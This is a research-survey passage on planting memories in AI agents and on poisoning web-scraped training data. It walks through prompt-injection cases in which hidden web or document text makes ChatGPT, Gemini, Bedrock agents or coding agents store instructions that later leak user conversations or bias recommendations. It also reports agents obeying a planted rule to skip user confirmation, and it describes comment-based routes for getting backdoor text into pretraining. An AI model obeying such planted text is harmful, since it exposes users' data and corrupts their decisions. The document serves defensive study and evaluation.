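Wu and colleagues proposed checking whether a stored answer is a likely reply to the new question. The check caught 81% to 100% of poisoned entries, depending on the type of attack, in a test with many factual questions. They warn that it could miss a recommendation for an obscure brand, because such an answer still reads naturally. It could therefore miss a planted preference for Alder kettles.

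Zhang, Yao and colleagues examine the stored question instead. In the attacks they studied, this question contained a version of a common question plus extra text that steered the model. Their software deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the rest becomes more similar to the new question, and whether the deleted part influenced the stored answer. It blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries while rejecting 5% of legitimate matches. But the method assumes the stored question contains everything the attacker wrote. If the attacker's text came from a web page, the stored question could be a shopper's ordinary question about kettles, with no suspicious part to delete.

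## Planted memories in deployed products

Most of the success rates so far come from systems that researchers set up for testing. Researchers have also planted memories in deployed products to show that it can be done, and businesses and malware authors have tried it for their own ends. The evidence from deployed products is thinner because hardly anyone has published how often such attempts fail.

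### Demonstrations by researchers

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. A month later he sent a more serious version, which he described that September in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. When the ChatGPT app for macOS read a single page he had prepared, it stored an instruction that it then loaded in every new conversation. From then on, the app sent whatever the user typed, and ChatGPT's replies, to a server Rehberger controlled.

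The stored instruction no longer depended on the page, although the theft would have stopped if the server had gone offline. The leak relied on an older flaw in how the app displayed images, which OpenAI had fixed in the web version in December 2023 but not in the macOS app. OpenAI closed the leak in September 2024, but according to Embrace The Red, a website or document could still make ChatGPT save arbitrary memories. One version of the attack text had stopped working in July, and Rehberger had to find a replacement, so a single failed attempt on a live product is weak evidence that the product is safe.

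Rehberger next targeted Google's assistant in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (February 2025). Gemini Advanced, the paid version, generally did not use its memory tool while processing untrusted content. Techzine reports that Google and other developers had restricted changes to long-term memory after the ChatGPT demonstration. Rehberger bypassed the restriction with a document that made Gemini include a conditional instruction in its summary. When the user gave an ordinary reply, Gemini treated the reply as a request to save the attacker's text. Dash and colleagues later tested the same kind of conditional instruction on OpenClaw.

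Gemini retained false facts about the user, including that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, but left open a possible fix. The attack required the user to bring in the document and keep chatting. Rehberger agreed that it depended partly on tricking the user, but argued that the effect on an individual could still be serious. Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts whenever it wrote to memory, but a user who missed the notice would have to find the false entry later among the genuine ones.

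The third demonstration used a commercial platform but not a product with real customers. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, described the attack in *When AI Remembers Too Much* in October 2025. The group built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making agents. A Bedrock agent with memory switched on summarises each session when it ends. The software adds the summary to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions, and developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

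In the demonstration, the user gave the assistant a link to a page about national parks. Hidden text on the page targeted the model that writes the summary, so the assistant's visible answer looked normal. The attacker's instruction ended up in the summary, and in later sessions the assistant silently sent the user's conversation history to an outside server.

Unit 42 used Amazon's default prompts but left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional set of protections, switched off. It described the problem as a general weakness of language models rather than a flaw in Bedrock. Amazon welcomed the research and said customers could easily reduce the risk by turning on the Guardrails policy against prompt attacks. The demonstration shows that a summary can carry an instruction from a web page into later sessions on this platform, but not how many deployed agents are exposed.

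Tenable's later *HackedGPT* lists seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques for ChatGPT, including one for persistence. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file caused ChatGPT to save an instruction to its memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each of the user's queries. Its similarity to Rehberger's 2024 result suggests that fixing one leak had not removed the danger of combining a planted memory with a different one. In small checks on live websites, Pulipaka and colleagues also confirmed that planted text could still enter the memory of several current assistants.

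Microsoft 365 Copilot has had similar problems. In a June post on protecting AI memory, Microsoft (2026) describes a shared document whose hidden text has no immediate effect. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers it, the assistant saves the attacker's content, and the attacker starts receiving updates to the user's schedule. Microsoft calls the scenario hypothetical and simplified but based it on cases reported by Rehberger and two other researchers, so it is unclear which steps worked in the real product. Microsoft says Copilot now screens content for injected instructions before saving it and checks each explicit memory write against the user's request.

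### Companies that want to be remembered

The best-documented real use of planted memories is in marketing. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's assistant with a message already filled in. A kettle retailer could use that message to request a summary of the page and also to tell the assistant to remember Alder as a trusted brand. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) named this practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

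Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the cases involved real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one of the companies sold security products. The researchers traced the trend to ready-made tools that their makers advertise as a way to be cited more often in AI answers.

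Unlike an instruction hidden in a page, this one reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so a model that has learned to distrust web content has less reason to refuse it. The user clicked the button to get a summary and probably didn't know that the click would also send the assistant a recommendation of a brand for future use.

The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the text, or how many later recommendations changed. It used a fictional website to demonstrate an assistant saving planted text, and says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as an executive who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider, are hypothetical.

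The effect would probably depend on what the assistant saves, since planted facts worked far more often than planted preferences in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Most of the prompts that Microsoft published are instructions to treat a site as a trusted source, which is closer to a preference. The most aggressive ones put whole product descriptions into memory, and an assistant might later repeat those as facts. Microsoft also says that an assistant told to trust a site might trust strangers' comments there too.

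People in search marketing take a milder view. Search Engine Land describes the buttons as shortcuts for readers and points out that they do not change Google rankings, retrain models or guarantee that an assistant will cite the site. Each click can affect only one person's assistant, so a company would need many clicks to reach as many people as it could by planting one passage in a shared search collection.

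Microsoft looked at links, while Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted instructions in web pages themselves. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Further cases from two other sources brought the total to about 15,400. Roughly 1,500 of these were meant to improve someone's reputation, while many others came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots.

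Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on such pages. The models followed the instructions in at most 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. These tests measured how models responded while summarising a page, so they provide little evidence about memory. The search also relied on known phrases from earlier attacks, so it would have missed a false claim about Alder's warranty, which contains no such phrase.

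### Malware that edits instruction files

In May 2026, the security company Socket found a malicious software campaign that it named TrapDoor. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers published more than 34 packages, in over 384 versions, on three public collections where programmers download code. The packages posed as tools for cryptocurrency and AI development, and stole passwords, keys and wallets.

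Some of them also planted text in the instruction files of two coding agents, Cursor and Claude Code. The hidden instructions told the agent to run a supposed security scan that would find the developer's secrets and send them out. These files were one of several ways the malware tried to stay on a computer, alongside conventional ones such as scheduled tasks.

The malware wrote to the files directly, so it avoided the step where Gadgil and Sunku's attempts with outside content had mostly failed. Whether an agent then obeys such a rule depends on the model. Uninstalling the package would probably leave the altered file in place, as with a malicious skill.

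The attackers also tried a method that needs no malware on the victim's computer. They submitted changes containing such files to well-known open-source AI projects, including LangChain and browser-use. Socket thinks they were probably testing whether maintainers would accept the files as ordinary contributions, which other developers' coding agents might then read. The Hacker News does not report that any project accepted the changes, or that any agent ran the scan. TrapDoor is good evidence that criminals now consider instruction files worth attacking, but the conventional malware could account for all of its thefts.

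### A constructed scenario in the news

Press coverage in August 2026 made planted memories sound like a new discovery. TechRadar claimed in the headline of *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* that the deception could last for months. The article was based on Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a post from Forcepoint, a security company that sells protection for AI agents.

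In the post, Faizan describes a hypothetical travel assistant that reads a page with hidden text about an emergency booking company. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. The post also includes a short program to illustrate the idea, with a note that it is "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". The program saves sentences that match fixed patterns and repeats them when someone asks about travel. It contains no language model, so it cannot show whether a real agent would save the text or act on it.

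TechRadar's article calls the work a threat model and a scenario, and it cautions that the success rates of one academic attack may be optimistic. But a reader who saw only the headline would have mistaken the scenario for a measured result. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) also drew on Forcepoint's warning and on comments from security experts, but it added no further evidence.

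The scenario is nonetheless plausible, because each step has a counterpart in a real experiment. Das and colleagues found that planted memories could still work after 100 harmless sessions, but those sessions were simulated and run one after another. A month of real use would also include product updates and users tidying up their notes.

### Harm to users

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists memory and context poisoning as a separate risk, with an attack on Gemini's memory as the example. Experts therefore take the threat seriously, but none of the accounts above identifies a user harmed by a planted memory. Apart from organised attempts to corrupt training data, the evidence of real use consists of marketing prompts, instructions on web pages and the TrapDoor files. In each case, the attempt is documented but not its effect on anyone's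 agent.

Such harm may still be uncommon. Simple attacks hidden in documents seldom worked on some current models, and the instructions Khodayari and colleagues collected from real pages rarely worked. Vendors have also blocked some of the attacks researchers reported to them. These findings are less reassuring about the marketing buttons, because their text arrives as a message from the user.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence, though, because victims would be hard to find. A shopper who gets a slightly worse kettle from an otherwise competent assistant has no reason to suspect its memory or report a problem. Outsiders cannot inspect users' memory stores, and even when an entry looks suspicious, it may be unclear whether it came from a web page or from something the user said.

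Microsoft found no criminals among its 50 examples, possibly in part because it searched links. The marketing prompts were easy to detect because the instruction was readable in the link. Someone planning fraud could hide the instruction in a document instead, where Microsoft's search would have missed it.

The companies that run assistants, and some of their business customers, can see more. Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, where security staff can compare them with other events. Microsoft describes its goal as a complete trail from the source text to the saved memory to its effect on later conversations. The logs belong to the customer, so a company that traced a bad decision to a planted memory could choose not to disclose it.

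## Blocking, finding and deleting planted memories

Audit logs can help a company trace a planted memory after it has done harm. Other defences act sooner, either before the agent saves anything, as it saves an entry, when it loads the entry in a later session, or just before it acts. If they all fail, someone has to find and delete the entry and anything the agent derived from it.

### Instructions and markers

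The simplest defence is a rule in the system prompt against saving what outside content asks for. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports that Anthropic's instructions for Claude's memory tool include a related rule against storing sensitive data or word-for-word commands. Opus 4.7 still saved false information in 5 of 10 attempts, even though in all 10 it either suspected an injection or questioned whether it should save the memory.

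Pulipaka and colleagues tested four prompt defences on models that write their own memories. The first was a plain instruction not to form memories from injected text, and the second was a version of that instruction improved by an automated search. The third labelled outside text and added a strict reminder not to save anything from inside the labels. The fourth combined the labels with the plain instruction. Each cell below gives the insertion rate for conversation goals, then the rate for action goals. "None" means that the model stored no planted entry of either kind.

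| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Improved instruction | Labels | Labels and plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 96.8% / 83.5% | None | 69.6% / 70.0% | 16.0% / 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 94.6% / 82.5% | 1.2% / 2.0% | 4.6% / 2.0% | 1.8% / 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 21.0% / 1.0% | None | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | None | None | None | None |
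| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 86.6% / 53.0% | 6.2% / 2.5% | 4.8% / 1.0% | 3.4% / 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 89.4% / 66.0% | 0.4% / 0.0% | 78.8% / 40.5% | 68.2% / 28.0% |

The plain instruction stopped every attack on Gemini but had little effect on GPT-5.4. Labels worked well on GPT-5.5 and Kimi, but DeepSeek still stored most of the conversation goals. A developer who switches models therefore has to retest the prompt. Some of these defences worked less well against attacks that the researchers had adapted to them. Neither version of the instruction made the models noticeably worse at saving what a user directly asked them to save.

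### Scanning for planted text

A scanner checks a document before the assistant reads it and removes suspicious passages. The best scanner in *Hidden in Memory*, which used the model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the attack text. That text contained an instruction to save something, which gave the scanner a clear target.

Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection filters on a wider range of memory attacks. They separated attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, from those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work.

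| Filter | Attacks detected | Harmless examples flagged | Detected, recognisable signs | Detected, ordinary-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as the filter, did best but missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate to 47.7% and its false alarm rate to 5.3%. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks slightly lowered its detection rate.

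Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, then at PromptArmor's rates only about 6% of the documents it flagged would be malicious. Users interrupted for each flag would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains why better pattern recognition would still miss some planted memories. In its example, a user has 20 Spotify playlists, but a planted memory gives the number as 15. The entry looks like any other piece of conversation, and only the number is wrong. A scanner would need the correct number to catch the error, and if that were available, the assistant would hardly need the memory. A false claim about Alder's warranty presents the same problem, although it could be checked against an outside source.

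Another approach examines the model's internal activity instead of the text. Pulipaka and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to use this activity to tell documents with planted text from clean ones. They scored the probes on how reliably they ranked planted documents above clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across six open-weight models, the best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95. The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers, which suggests that the probes detected how the model processed the attack and not merely unusual wording.

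Probes did not transfer easily between models. With a simple method of matching two models' internal activity, the probes scored close to chance, at 0.48 to 0.54. A better alignment raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.85, near the 0.77 to 0.88 that probes trained on the target model achieved in the same comparison. This defence requires access to a model's internal activity, so for commercial models the developer would have to run it. The planted documents also contained instructions to save a memory, so a probe trained on them might miss a false claim that comes without such an instruction.

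### Checking entries as the agent saves them

A record of where a memory entry came from can help block planted memories even if their content looks harmless. In *SMSR* (2026), approved software attaches a cryptographic signature to each entry it writes, and the system rejects entries without a valid one. This reduced the success rate of unsigned attacks to zero and left the agent's usefulness at 90%, the same as without the defence. Attackers who could get their entries signed succeeded in 37.8% of trials, even with a second layer of protection.

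Planted web text usually reaches memory through the agent, which has permission to write there. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves which component wrote an entry but not that the entry is true. Checks for unusual entries can also fail, because an attacker can make a false entry look normal or plant enough similar ones that they become the norm. It is therefore useful to record where each claim originally came from, such as a kettle review rather than the user. Agents that mix web pages and user messages in one context can lose track of the source before they save anything.

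Asking the user to approve entries avoids some of these problems. A shopper can tell at once that she never expressed a preference for Alder, which no scanner could detect. She is less able to judge a claim about warranties, and she may approve entries without reading them if the assistant asks too often. None of the tests in this section measured how often users would approve a planted entry.

### Entries that look harmless alone

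A check on each new memory entry can miss an attack even when it judges that entry correctly. Gao, Xia and colleagues built the benchmark *MemPoison* to study such cases. Its 1,227 test cases include single false entries, attacks split over several entries, and dormant instructions that apply only in a particular situation. In a split attack, three notes about a company's servers might each look routine but together direct the agent to the attacker's machine. A dormant instruction might have no effect until the user asks for the monthly financial report.

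The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack columns below show how often the agent's response matched the attacker's target, and the last column shows accuracy with no planted entries in memory.

| Defence | Single entry | Split attack | Dormant instruction | All attacks | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
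| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Filtering out unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% | 94.0% |
| Checking new entries for consistency | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| A language model judging each new entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Source weighting, consistency check and unusual-entry filter | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

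The consistency check stopped most single entries but let through far more of the other two types. Favouring reliable sources at retrieval had almost the opposite effect. It did little against single entries, but it can break a split attack by keeping out even one of the entries that must load together. When all the entries in a split attack loaded together despite a check when they were written, they changed the response in 83.6% of cases.

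Combining the defences worked best and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, though about one attack in nine still succeeded. A stricter check when the agent saves a memory could block more parts of an attack, but each part looks like something a user might want the agent to remember, so the check would also block useful entries.

### A save policy and a retrieval screen

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested defences that act when memories are written and when they are retrieved, and measured the drawbacks of those defences. Their attacker sends an email or calendar invitation to an office worker whose assistant processes it automatically. They adapted five memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL) to work as this kind of assistant and ran each with four models: the small Llama 3.1 8B and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini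 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before each attack, the memory held a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events.

Without a defence, the assistants stored the planted text in about 98% of tests, and the attack later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average. ExpeL was the least vulnerable, with rates as low as 28%. It stores past work as examples, and Torres and colleagues think an agent treats an example as less authoritative than a fact.

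Ordinary injection filters gave little protection here too. DataFilter detected none of the attack messages. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the attack messages written as direct orders but only 6% of those that had the same aim but were worded as information or polite requests.

The researchers' own defence, AM-Sentry, has three save policies. The most permissive asks a language model whether an entry is likely to be useful. The middle one has the model give four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness for future tasks (u), reliability (r), type of content (t) and origin (o). Software then calculates two totals:

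U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The software saves an entry if its value, U, is above 0.4 and its risk, V, is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so the software gives an instruction in such an email a risk of 0.8 and rejects it. A fact has a type score of 0, so its risk is zero whatever its source. This may be one reason the middle policy still let through at least 70% of the planted entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

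The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist. It rejects an entry if the model rates its potential for harm too high. Otherwise it combines the remaining scores, giving the most weight to the source and to whether the entry concerns sensitive data. A second model then checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first. Under this policy, three of the models let an average of 15% of planted entries into memory, but Llama let in 77%, apparently because it could not reliably apply such a detailed format.

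AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the agent retrieves them. A model drops those that are irrelevant, contain instructions from an untrusted source, contradict trusted information, or make unverifiable claims. With both this screen and the strictest policy, attacks succeeded in less than 12% of tests on average with each of the three stronger models and in about 20% with Llama.

The defenses made the stronger models only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues asked the assistants questions about the simulated week and gave them tasks based on it, including some that depended on changed dates or contact details. They scored answers from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones. With A-MEM, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen lowered this score by 0.01 to 0.04. DeepSeek's scores barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini chose the right tool less often under the most permissive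 policy than with no policy, but its accuracy generally improved as the policies became stricter.

The defence reduced performance more in other tests. Llama blocked legitimate entries along with planted ones, and its scores fell even under the most permissive policy. ExpeL's results also tended to get worse as the policies became stricter. The researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and their attackers did not know about the defence. They tested only email and calendar invitations, so the figures may not hold for web pages, where a source is often harder to classify than a colleague or a client.

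Torres and colleagues also tried a standard injection text that was not designed for memory. It almost never worked against three of the five systems, although those three were highly vulnerable to text written to be remembered. In a September 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Given Torres and colleagues' finding, that result does not by itself establish how often the model would save planted text or act on it later.

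### Confirming risky actions

A product can require the user's approval before the agent pays someone, sends a file or changes a security setting. Results from Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, suggest that this would catch attacks that little else stops. They ran 310 cases from office work, daily life and coding in 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The agent recalled the planted content in 76.1% of cases and let it shape a decision in 53.7%. In 50.3%, the whole attack succeeded and had a real effect in the test environment, such as sending data to the wrong recipient. So once the content had influenced a decision, the attack nearly always succeeded.

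In one case, the planted rule told a smart-home assistant to share information about locks and cameras with a repair company without asking again. The agent followed the rule in all four set-ups the researchers examined, each with a different memory system. Asking the user for confirmation is therefore weak protection if the model can skip it, so the surrounding software has to enforce it. Confirmation also helps only with actions that look risky, which would not include ranking Alder first in a list of kettles.

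### Deleting the entry

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Code all let users see and delete at least some of what they store, but deleting the visible entry may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the contamination can return from summaries, search indexes and copies.

Finding every relevant entry is the hard part, because a user who has only noticed a strange recommendation doesn't know which entries were planted. In *MemPoison*, the researchers knew which entries they had planted and kept them out of the agent's retrieved memories. Between 88.9% and 95.7% of the poisoned responses then became clean, depending on the type of attack.

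Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could repair their own memory when given a neutral request that did not identify the planted content. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of cases, but they did so without losing or damaging any necessary good memories in only 56.1%.

The results depended heavily on the whole set-up. With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, full repair succeeded in 93.3% of cases in OpenClaw but only 24.0% in Hermes. The researchers ran each case once per set-up, so small differences mean little, but this one is too large to ignore. A memory system's delete function alone is evidently not enough to predict how well an agent will use it.

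*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tries to limit the damage by weakening suspicious memories and later restoring those that prove harmless. In tests on an agent for hospital records, accuracy was 85.0% at the best restoration setting and 67.4% with no restoration. The attacks' success rate was the same in both cases.

### Whether the influence is gone

An assistant can stop mentioning something while its memory still contains enough evidence to infer it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MemCut* for 456 secrets that users had asked an assistant to forget. The secrets were true facts, not planted ones, and ordinary messages elsewhere in the conversation supported each of them without stating it. The researchers deleted every message that stated the secret and everything the system had derived from those messages. When they gave a model the remaining evidence directly,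 it could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets.

Deleting ten more messages, which a model picked from 20 search results, left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable. Ten deletions could have removed enough evidence for every secret, but the search often missed the right messages. In one set-up, the assistant recovered 4.2% of the secrets through its own search, but the same model recovered 54.2% when given the surviving evidence. Questioning the assistant would therefore have made that deletion look almost complete.

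These rates do not apply directly to planted memories. A claim from a single page has no independent support in the user's history when it arrives. It can gain support once the agent acts on it, because an order for an Alder kettle or a later question about descaling the kettle would support the same preference.

*memorywire* (2026) describes a test of recovery that penalises both incomplete and excessive deletion. It puts 30 planted entries in a memory store, applies a repair method and calculates:

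Recovery = [2ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

ER is the share of planted content removed, UR is the share of useful memory kept, and RR measures how well the repair keeps planted content from returning. Doing nothing scores zero overall because it removes no planted content, and wiping the whole store scores zero because it keeps no useful memory. A repair that relied on scanning the entries' content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the memory, and records of where entries came from worked best.

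Rolling memory back to a version saved before the attack can remove copies that nobody has identified. But it also discards what the agent has legitimately learned since that version was saved, and the user has to know roughly when the planted text arrived. Automatic methods failed completely when a planted instruction was part of a genuine entry from a trusted source, because deleting the entry would also destroy the true information. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

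A test of full recovery would also have to follow the agent after the repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes that a clean answer immediately after deletion cannot show what happens when the agent resumes learning. Chen and colleagues judged repair by the final contents of the memory store, so they did not measure whether the agent's later behaviour had returned to normal. AfterDeleteBench, a benchmark that the survey of long-term memory security describes, comes closer to such a test. It compares agents that had information deleted with agents that never encountered it, and checks whether the information returns to memory or reappears in a later session.

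## How planted text enters web-scraped training data

Deleting a planted memory does not remove copies of the same page that a developer has collected for training. Planted text takes more steps to reach a model through training than to reach an agent's memory. A crawler has to fetch the page, and the page has to pass a series of filters before any model trains on it. The person who planted the text has little control over these steps.

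### From web page to training data

Commercial developers rarely publish how they prepare their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its open models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute started with 104 releases of the public web archive Common Crawl, ending in December 2024.

| Stage | What it mainly discards | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | Pages that crawlers can't reach or read, and the menus and code around the main text | 252.6 billion |
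| Rule-based and language filters | Spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages, pages full of symbols, text in other languages | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of duplicates | Exact copies, near-copies and long repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality scoring and mixing | Low-scoring pages and surplus pages on some topics | 3.15 billion |

Publishing a page doesn't guarantee that crawlers will collect its text. Website owners can turn crawlers away, for example with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. Common Crawl also saves a page as the server first sends it, without running the JavaScript code that many sites use to load their text, so text that visitors see can be missing from the archive.

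Duplicate removal can eliminate a planted line or leave it in place. When Olmo 3's developers found several near-copies of a page, they kept the most recently crawled one. If a retailer corrects its kettle page and the crawler returns, the corrected version could replace the one with the Alder line. If the retailer takes the page down instead, the old version stays in the collection because there is no newer one to replace it.

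At the last stage, a classifier scored each page by comparing it with examples of helpful explanations and chats. The developers then decided how much text to take from each topic and quality level. In one of their examples, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times, so a line planted on a highly rated page could appear in the training data more than once.

About 1.2% of the original documents contributed to the final mix. This understates how often a page's text was included, because many of the discarded documents were copies of pages that stayed. Without duplicate removal, the other stages kept roughly 5%. Web pages supplied 76% of the final training text, and most of the rest came from academic papers and code.

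*Olmo 3* appeared nearly a year after the last web crawl it used, so a page could have been offline for most of that year and still have influenced the model.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Research on poisoned training data had long assumed that an attacker could somehow alter a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could do this in practice.

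Large image collections often consist of captions and web addresses, so each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses are on lapsed domains that anyone can buy. Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of entries. Some earlier attacks had needed only that share or less.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which developers usually obtain as a periodic snapshot. Editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but a change that is present when the snapshot captures an article stays in it permanently. They estimated that an attacker could have placed text in 6.5% of English articles this way. They based the estimate on past edit records and made no edits themselves. The estimate doesn't account for the rate limits and bans that would probably stop anyone from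 editing on that scale.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers of ten datasets, six gained cryptographic hashes, which work as fingerprints of the original images. The researchers also added a check to the most popular download program that can discard images that no longer match their hashes. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until editors had reviewed recent changes.

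"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports no signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain method against the two image collections checked for it. It also warns that Common Crawl would be harder to protect, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with, and an ordinary page may change completely for legitimate reasons.

### Planted comments and the HalfLife estimate

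Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies how text can be planted elsewhere on the web through public discussion areas, where people can add to pages they don't own. A comment under a kettle review becomes part of the page, so a crawler collects it along with the review.

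Their analysis, HalfLife, estimates the chance that text planted in this way reaches the finished training data:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages where an outsider can place text. P(captured) is the share of comments planted on those pages that remain after text extraction, and P(not filtered) is the share of the remaining pages that pass the filters.

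The researchers posted nothing on real websites. They searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl for comment systems and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments in archived pages with planted text averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with tools that Olmo 3's developers had used. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Together, the filters kept 5.5%:

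0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

The resulting chance of success for a page picked at random from the crawl is 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. For a page known to have comments, the chance is about 4%.

Pages with planted comments passed the filters slightly less often than pages with their original comments, which passed 7.2% of the time. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. Having a language model revise the planted text over several rounds did not significantly improve its chance of passing. The filters evaluate whole pages, so the article above a comment probably affects the result more than the comment does.

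The estimate may be too high for real websites. The 3.4% includes pages where people need an account to comment. In a separate count by platform, only 23% of pages with comments had a form open to everyone, and moderators or spam filters would stop some of those posts. The sample also came from a single crawl, so it couldn't reproduce the repeated visits that account for many of the duplicates in a full archive. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

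Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more text than all of Wikipedia, but planting that much would mean commenting on every page that allows it. Their more realistic scenario uses an earlier finding that 250 documents can be enough to create a backdoor. They estimate that an attacker would have to try posting on 100,000 to 1 million web pages to get 250 planted pages into the training data, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

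Advertisers can also put text on other people's pages, but the researchers found no sign that this text reaches web-scraped training data. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Nearly all the slots were empty placeholders that a browser would fill later. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, they found no text written by an advertiser in the part of the page that a crawler could extract.

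### Whether the planted comments change a model

Planted text is useful to an attacker only if it changes how the model behaves. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text that included statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

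Models trained on clean text favoured the promoted company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, before and after instruction tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
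| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
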